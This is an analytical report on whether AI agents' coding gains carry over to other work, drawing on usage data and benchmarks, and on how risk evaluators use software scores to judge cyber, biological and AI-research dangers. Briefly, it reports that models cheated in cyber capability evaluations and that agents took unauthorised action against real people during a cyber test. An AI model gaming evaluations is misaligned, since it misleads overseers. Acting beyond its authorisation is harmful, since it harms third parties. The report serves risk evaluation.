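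Completion rates also don't suggest that agents are strictly limited to tasks a program can grade. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each completed about 21% of the freelance projects, which people graded, but only 8% and 7% of the assignments in SWE-CoWork, which a program grades. Unlike the assignments, the freelance projects came with a full brief and required no conversations. A client may also overlook a small flaw, while a software assignment fails if a single test fails. How much an agent has to find out, and how many separate things it has to get right, may matter more than whether the grader is a person or a program.

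Developers can also write checks for messy work. *ClawMark* describes 100 office tasks in 13 professional settings, all scored by fixed rules. The agent works over several simulated days, and information changes between its turns, sometimes without notice. GPT-5.4, an older model, scored 55.0, according to *ClawMark Says Frontier Models Top Out at 55 on Coworker Tasks*. So the boundary between checkable and uncheckable work will move as people write better checks.

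Rapid gains on freelance projects could come from training with rubrics and model judges, or from habits that agents learned on checkable tasks and applied elsewhere. To tell these apart, a developer could train one copy of a model only on tasks with automatic checks and another copy on the same tasks plus work graded by rubrics. If people accepted nearly as many freelance projects from the first copy as from the second, training on checkable tasks would be improving work well beyond those tasks.

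## Where are agents used in practice?

In the first half of 2026, people used agents more for software than for any other kind of work, but use outside software was growing faster. Usage is an unreliable guide to what agents can do, because it also depends on employers' rules, people's habits and how a company packages its product. In about four months, lawyers at OpenAI went from hardly using agents to using them for most of their AI work.

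### How much of the use is software?

Companies measure agent use in different units. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or sending a message) by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports shares of Claude Code sessions, and its *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) does the same for a product aimed at office workers. OpenAI counts the people who use Codex each week.

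| Product | Unit | Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents built by Anthropic's customers | Tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 998,481 | Nearly 50% software engineering |
| Claude Code | Sessions | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 400,000 | 56% writing, fixing or testing code |
| Claude Cowork | Sessions | 11 to 31 May 2026 | 1.2 million | About 16% software and infrastructure |
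| Codex | Weekly users | June 2026 | More than 5 million | About 20% knowledge workers, with developers the largest group |

Counting tool calls overstates software's share of agent use, because coding jobs tend to need many calls, such as repeated edits to one file. If a typical coding job took five times as many calls as other jobs, software could account for half of all calls but only one in six jobs. Even so, no other field accounted for more than a few percent of the calls.

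Averages over users can also differ widely from totals. Johnston and colleagues found that, in organisations outside OpenAI, Codex produced 1.9% of the average legal worker's output from Codex and ChatGPT, but 17.6% of the output of all legal workers combined. Most legal workers hardly used the agent, while a few used it heavily. These percentages would result if, for example, two in a hundred legal workers used only Codex, the rest used only ChatGPT, and each Codex user generated about ten times as much text as each ChatGPT user.

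According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on organisations' accounts between August 2025 and early June 2026. These multiples are large mostly because so few non-developers used Codex at the start. By June, 17.3% of OpenAI's active organisational users and fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

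The share of coding in a chat product may also fall only because programmers have switched to another tool. Coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that it was shifting towards Claude Code. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes another cause, which is that early users favour coding and later users bring a wider range of tasks.

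All these figures come from companies that sell agents, and they predate the models released in the autumn. In mid-November, Anthropic still listed its Economic Index dashboard as last updated on 26 June.

### Accountants and managers with a coding agent

The Claude Code study covers about 235,000 people. A model inferred each person's occupation from clues such as file names and legal or financial documents, and succeeded in about 70% of sessions. It was instructed not to treat coding as a sign that someone was a programmer, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing contract clauses counted as a lawyer. Software and mathematical occupations formed the largest group, followed by business and finance. Management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest among those outside software.

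Most sessions that weren't mainly for writing, fixing or testing code still involved software. People ran or configured programs in 17% of all sessions, and planned changes or worked out how a system behaved in 14%. Only 13% produced data analysis or prose. That share rose from about 10% to 20% over the seven months, while the share for fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

A model read each transcript and judged whether the person had achieved their goal, because Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the results. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

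The model also rated people's expertise at the task based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow counts as an expert at that task.

| Group | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
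| Intermediate users and above | 28% to 33% | 91% to 92% |
| Software occupations, sessions producing code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions producing code | 29% | 88% |

The first two rows compare similar work of similar value in the same month. Having a software job was associated with a verified success rate 5 percentage points higher, while having a working knowledge of the task was associated with one at least 13 points higher. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

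The expertise result is less clear than it looks because both ratings came from the same transcript, so a session that went badly may have made its user look less competent. The rating also doesn't separate people who understand accounting from people who understand the accounting software, since expertise at a task can include knowledge of the code.

Experts also got more actions out of each instruction than novices did. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point scale added 9%, or about 41% from novice to expert. Without adjustment, the gap was 140%, with about 12 actions per instruction for experts and five for novices.

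The occupational comparison covers people from many professions who had an agent write code, so it can't show that the agent is as good at law or accounting as at programming. It does suggest how coding gains could still reach those professions. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An accountant can supply the rules and catch the mistakes at the end of the month, so a better coding agent will produce a better script even if it is no better at accounting.

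If work continues to divide this way, heavy use by accountants will make agents seem more capable of working alone than they are, while tests of unaided agents, such as the Remote Labor Index, will underestimate what an agent and an expert can do together. Anthropic suggests watching whether users' expertise starts to matter less, which would be a sign that models were supplying more of the judgement.

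The time people have to exercise that judgement may come to limit how much they use agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic. The use of agents in a field could therefore level off because its experts have no time left to check results, even while agents continue to improve.

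### Coding agents sold for office work

After Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, people who had never opened a terminal began using it to sort folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas. The company launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 to offer the same abilities through an ordinary chat window. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's files and programs. Users can queue several tasks and leave the agent to work through them in parallel, according to aicentral's *Cowork*. The agent can turn a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses or draft a report from scattered notes.

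OpenAI has adapted Codex in a similar way. The Next Web describes six plugins for particular job roles, which connect the agent to 62 business applications and include 110 ready-made skills.

Business processes and operations made up 33.4% of the sampled Cowork sessions, and content creation and copywriting another 16.4%. Anthropic calls much of this "the work around the work", which includes status reports, slide decks and onboarding checklists. Legal and compliance work made up only 1.3%, but the classifier sorted sessions by task, so a session in which a lawyer formatted a document might be counted under another category. The classifier had no separate category for finance, marketing or human resources, which helps explain why the share for business operations was so large.

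The product seems to affect how much people delegate. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. People who write articles with a coding tool are probably unusual, but Claude Code users also gave the agent more freedom than chat and Cowork users did when both groups used the same model.

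There is much less evidence about results. The Cowork data don't measure success. When Cowork launched, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported a common complaint that office AI tools produce "workslop", work so full of mistakes that correcting it takes more time than the tool saved. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 86% reported gains in speed and 69% in quality, but people who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, so such surveys tend to leave them out.

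Wilmers and colleagues offer firmer evidence from inside Anthropic. Sales representatives each closed more deals, staff processed more contracts, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. However, a fast-growing company has more customers to sell to and more contracts to process each month, which could explain some of these gains. Comparing early adopters with colleagues in the same job who adopted later would help remove the effect of growth.

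### Why lawyers might hardly use agents

Comparing OpenAI's legal staff with those at other companies helps test whether low use of an agent means weak ability. In January 2026, Codex produced almost none of the AI output of OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff. Its share reached about 20% by early April and roughly 75% within another month. Lawyers at other companies could use the same agent, but its share of the average legal worker's output there was only 1.9% in June. OpenAI had run training sessions and set no limit on use. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, use would be similar wherever the same model was available.

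This is good evidence that something besides ability was holding other lawyers back, but poor evidence that Codex does legal work well. OpenAI's staff had strong reasons to use their employer's product, and the volume of text doesn't measure its quality. Some of the work may not have been legal work, since engineering and coding made up more than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex.

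Confidentiality and liability are likely reasons for caution about using agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* suggests that privacy rules and risk-averse cultures may have slowed the chatbot's adoption in health care. Agents that act on patient records should face at least as much resistance. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A court filing is much harder to take back than an agent's change to code, which programmers can usually undo.

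Habit and office politics also affect where agents are used. Executives told Peck (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026) that most companies that have bought AI tools haven't worked out what to do with them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Some of these companies had shelved automation that worked, and one law firm went back to its old process after staff objected, according to 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026).

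Programmers' habits can also limit how much they use agents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the time Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled in the longest-running sessions, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious requests partly caused it.

In other cases, weak ability is a better explanation. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. These managers had Claude and used it for other things, so lack of access can't explain the gap. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, said AI can't exercise judgement or manage people.

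Researchers show a similar pattern. Data analysis made up 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analyzing it. They seem to use the agent for the part of research that code does well, although they may also prefer to come up with ideas themselves.

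### Telling ability from use

Success rates from real use don't settle whether software-engineering gains transfer to other domains, because people choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose an agent can do 80 of 100 common programming tasks and 30 of 100 common legal tasks. Once programmers and lawyers learn which tasks it can do, they will delegate only those, and the agent will succeed nearly every time in both fields.

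In January 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude could perform by combining the tasks that appear in its usage data, Claude's success rate on each, and each task's importance to the job. This improves on counting sessions, but it can't tell a forbidden task from an impossible one. Imagine a job that is half legal research, where the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and 30% letters, where it succeeds 80% of the time. The remaining 20% is reviewing client files, which the firm doesn't let agents see. The estimate would be

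$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.54$$

whether agents would be excellent at reviewing files or hopeless.

A firm could measure agents' ability separately from their use by running a blind comparison like GDPval's on a random sample of its past tasks, with clients' names removed. The sample would include kinds of tasks that nobody at the firm delegates to agents. If the agent did well on those, something other than ability must be limiting its use.

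The firm could look for the cause by keeping the same model and changing one thing at a time. It might give half its offices a version approved for confidential files, a connection to the records system, or insurance against the agent's errors, and see which change raised use. Where use is already high, it could check whether this reflects only enthusiasm by recording how much of the agent's work people keep, how long they spend correcting it, and whether they still delegate the same tasks six months later.

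## What do software tests tell risk evaluators about general autonomy?

Risk evaluators have to judge whether a new model could do serious harm before many people have it, so they can't wait for records of use. Software tests are quick to run and easy to score. A high score is good evidence that an agent could help with a cyber attack, and some evidence that it could speed up AI research. It is much weaker evidence about fraud or biological weapons, which require winning people's trust or getting physical work done.

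### From a coding score to a danger

Suppose an agent completes half of the software tasks that take people sixteen hours. An evaluator worried about fraud might reason like this:

1. The agent can do long software tasks without help.
2. So it can do most kinds of long work without help.
3. So it could run a fraud for weeks, winning victims' trust by email, opening bank accounts and producing documents when a bank asks for them.

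Using software tests to judge how well an agent can do work in general depends on software gains transferring to other domains, or at least on performance in those domains rising and falling with performance in software. Whether an agent that can do work in general could also commit fraud depends on what fraud requires, such as knowledge of how banks check new customers.

If a model was trained much like earlier ones, evaluators may be able to estimate its other abilities from its coding score, because these have risen together in the past. But if a developer spent a year training a model on software alone, a high coding score might no longer indicate skill at deceiving people.

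METR warns against generalizing from software to other work. In its running record of time horizons, it says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It explains that its tasks are mostly technical, that it expects horizons to vary greatly between domains, and that most jobs also involve other people and have results that no program can score.

### Two possible errors

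If agents' coding skill transfers poorly to other domains, software tests overstate what an agent could do with people, institutions or physical things. A developer relying on those tests might hold back a useful model or spend its safety budget on the wrong danger. An evaluator who has learned that coding transfers poorly can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a high score even when the danger being assessed consists mostly of software work.

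Developers' own risk assessments suggest how far the dangers can come apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Opus 5.5 had scored 13 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. The results for particular dangers were less uniform:

| Danger | Opus 5.5 compared with Mythos 5.1 |
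|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | As good or better on every test reported |
| Automated AI research | At the same level or slightly above |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Only modestly different, with several important weaknesses remaining |
| Covert influence campaigns | Slightly less capable |

Anyone extrapolating from the coding score would have expected a clear increase in all four. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the influence test used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. But the result is a reason to doubt that a single score can measure every danger.

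Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for each domain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two for biology, neither of which refers to coding. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher.

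### Dangers that need no transfer

A cyber attack consists largely of reading, running and changing code, so evaluators can infer the danger directly from software skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, puts the equivalent figure for METR's software tasks at 4.2 months. The similar rates suggest that software progress is a good guide to progress in hacking, although the two measures overlap because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than AISI's trend predicted.

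AISI also built two simulated networks for longer attacks. One, a company network called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to break. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Succeeding 30% of the time would be poor for an employee, but an attacker can often try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76$$

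When failure has few consequences, a 50% time horizon can make an agent seem less dangerous than it is. Failure matters more in fraud, because a suspicious victim may warn the bank.

These simulated networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. A real attacker may first have to trick an employee into giving up a password, and coding skill may not help much with that. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, but the current results don't show how agents would do against a well-protected company.

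The tests have also become too easy. AISI's main set has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task because success rates are otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models look weaker than they are. Cheating can make them look stronger than they are, and in July AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

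Software skill can also contribute to risks that lie mainly outside software. In October 2026, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Some of these tools could help with dangerous research, and their makers may restrict access to them. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a scientific paper, better coding makes that restriction less effective, even if the agent is no better at biology.

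### Automating AI research

AI research involves a lot of coding, but also choosing what to study and interpreting results. Software tests can therefore overstate how much of it agents could do. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, but models are improving. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 borderline above its bar for this work, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

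Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by measuring whether research is going faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold that Anthropic adopted in July. The company has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, so a coding score alone can't trigger the threshold. The increase also has to be plausibly due to AI and not, for example, to more computing power.

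This measure also has problems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra, who didn't work on that study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In September, Anthropic had said that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling due to AI.

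A range of 1.3 to 3 can't settle whether the true figure is above 2. Outsiders can't easily check the range either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Measuring the pace of research also gives little advance warning, since research has to speed up before anyone can observe the change. Tests of particular skills can give earlier warning, but only if evaluators choose the right skills.

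### The last skills to be automated

In its 2025 study of different domains, METR argued that the date and speed of automation probably depend on the last skills to be automated, both in AI research and in the wider economy. Suppose a job requires several skills, each at a horizon of $H$. If an agent's horizon for skill $i$ is now $h_i$ and doubles every $d_i$ months, the agent can do the whole job after

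$$T = \max_i \; d_i \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h_i}\right)$$

months. Here are some invented numbers for an agent that would run a small import business alone, if the business needs a 40-hour horizon in everything:

| Skill | Horizon now | Doubling time | Months until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 20 hours | 4 months | 4 |
| Operating business software | 1 hour | 4 months | 21 |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 5 minutes | 12 months | 107 |

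It will be almost nine years before the agent can run the business alone, and faster progress in coding wouldn't shorten that time unless it also improved negotiation. An evaluator who tracked only coding would expect the agent to be ready in four months.

The same reasoning limits how much partial automation can speed up work. If agents do a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

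$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If coding takes half of researchers' time and agents make it ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Making research ten times faster would require agents to speed up at least 90% of the work, including parts that software tests don't measure. A doubling like the one METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore possible while agents are still poor at much of the job.

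But researchers can change how they work. If experiments become quick to code, a team might try twenty ideas instead of taking a month to choose the best one, so weak judgement would matter less than the formula implies. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. This is evidence that the missing skills won't hold research back soon, although a bottleneck can be hard to recognise before work slows down.

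The argument about last skills also gives little reassurance about misuse, because a person can supply the skills the agent lacks. For example, a fraudster who is persuasive on the phone may only need an agent that can build a convincing website.

### Testing each danger directly

One remedy is to test the skills that a particular danger requires and measure how much an agent helps a person. Anthropic did this for biology with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth metals. Both were presumably safer substitutes for weapons research. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

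Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and at computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. A software test might well have detected the skill at computation, but it would probably have missed the poor judgement about biology.

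Tests like this take a lot of people's time. If all 32 participants used their full 16 hours, the trial took 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks for one person, excluding the time to grade the reports. METR's software evaluation needs about 1,000 automated runs, six for each task. The runs could finish in a day, but repairs and checks for cheating usually extend the process to one or two weeks. METR also had to pay people to do the tasks, but it can reuse their completion times for every new model.

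Direct tests cover only the dangers someone has thought of, and their results can be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have crossed it. Running the tests can also cause harm. AISI disclosed that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

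### Sampling many domains

The other remedy is to test agents on a wide range of ordinary work. This directly checks whether software ability extends elsewhere, and it could give some warning of dangers that nobody has thought to test for. METR's 2025 comparison was a less demanding version of this, but it included hardly any fields where agents were weak. A better sample would need experts in every field to write tasks, complete them while being timed, and grade the agents' work.

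Long tasks are especially hard to build. A contributor to the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most jobs that take people more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. For example, someone may need to wait for a colleague or consult a customer halfway through. The contributor suggests having AI judges estimate how long tasks would take people, which would save the cost of timing them. But evaluators would have to check those estimates against real human times, which are scarcest for the longest tasks.

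Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show whether they are a valid measure, especially for new or longer sets of tasks. This matters most outside software, where a task that takes people longer may be no harder for an agent.

An average score across a broad sample of work can also hide the skill that matters. An agent might do well in fifty ordinary occupations and badly at deceiving people, or the reverse. Ordinary work also leaves out much of what a criminal does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found rapid improvement in every domain AISI tested, but AISI had chosen those domains for their importance to security and public safety. The finding is therefore more relevant to risk than an average across occupations, but less informative about general ability.

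Evaluators could use software scores and a modest sample of other work to decide when to run the expensive tests. Before testing for each danger directly, they could also write down what the software score predicts. After several releases, they would know how well the score had predicted each danger.
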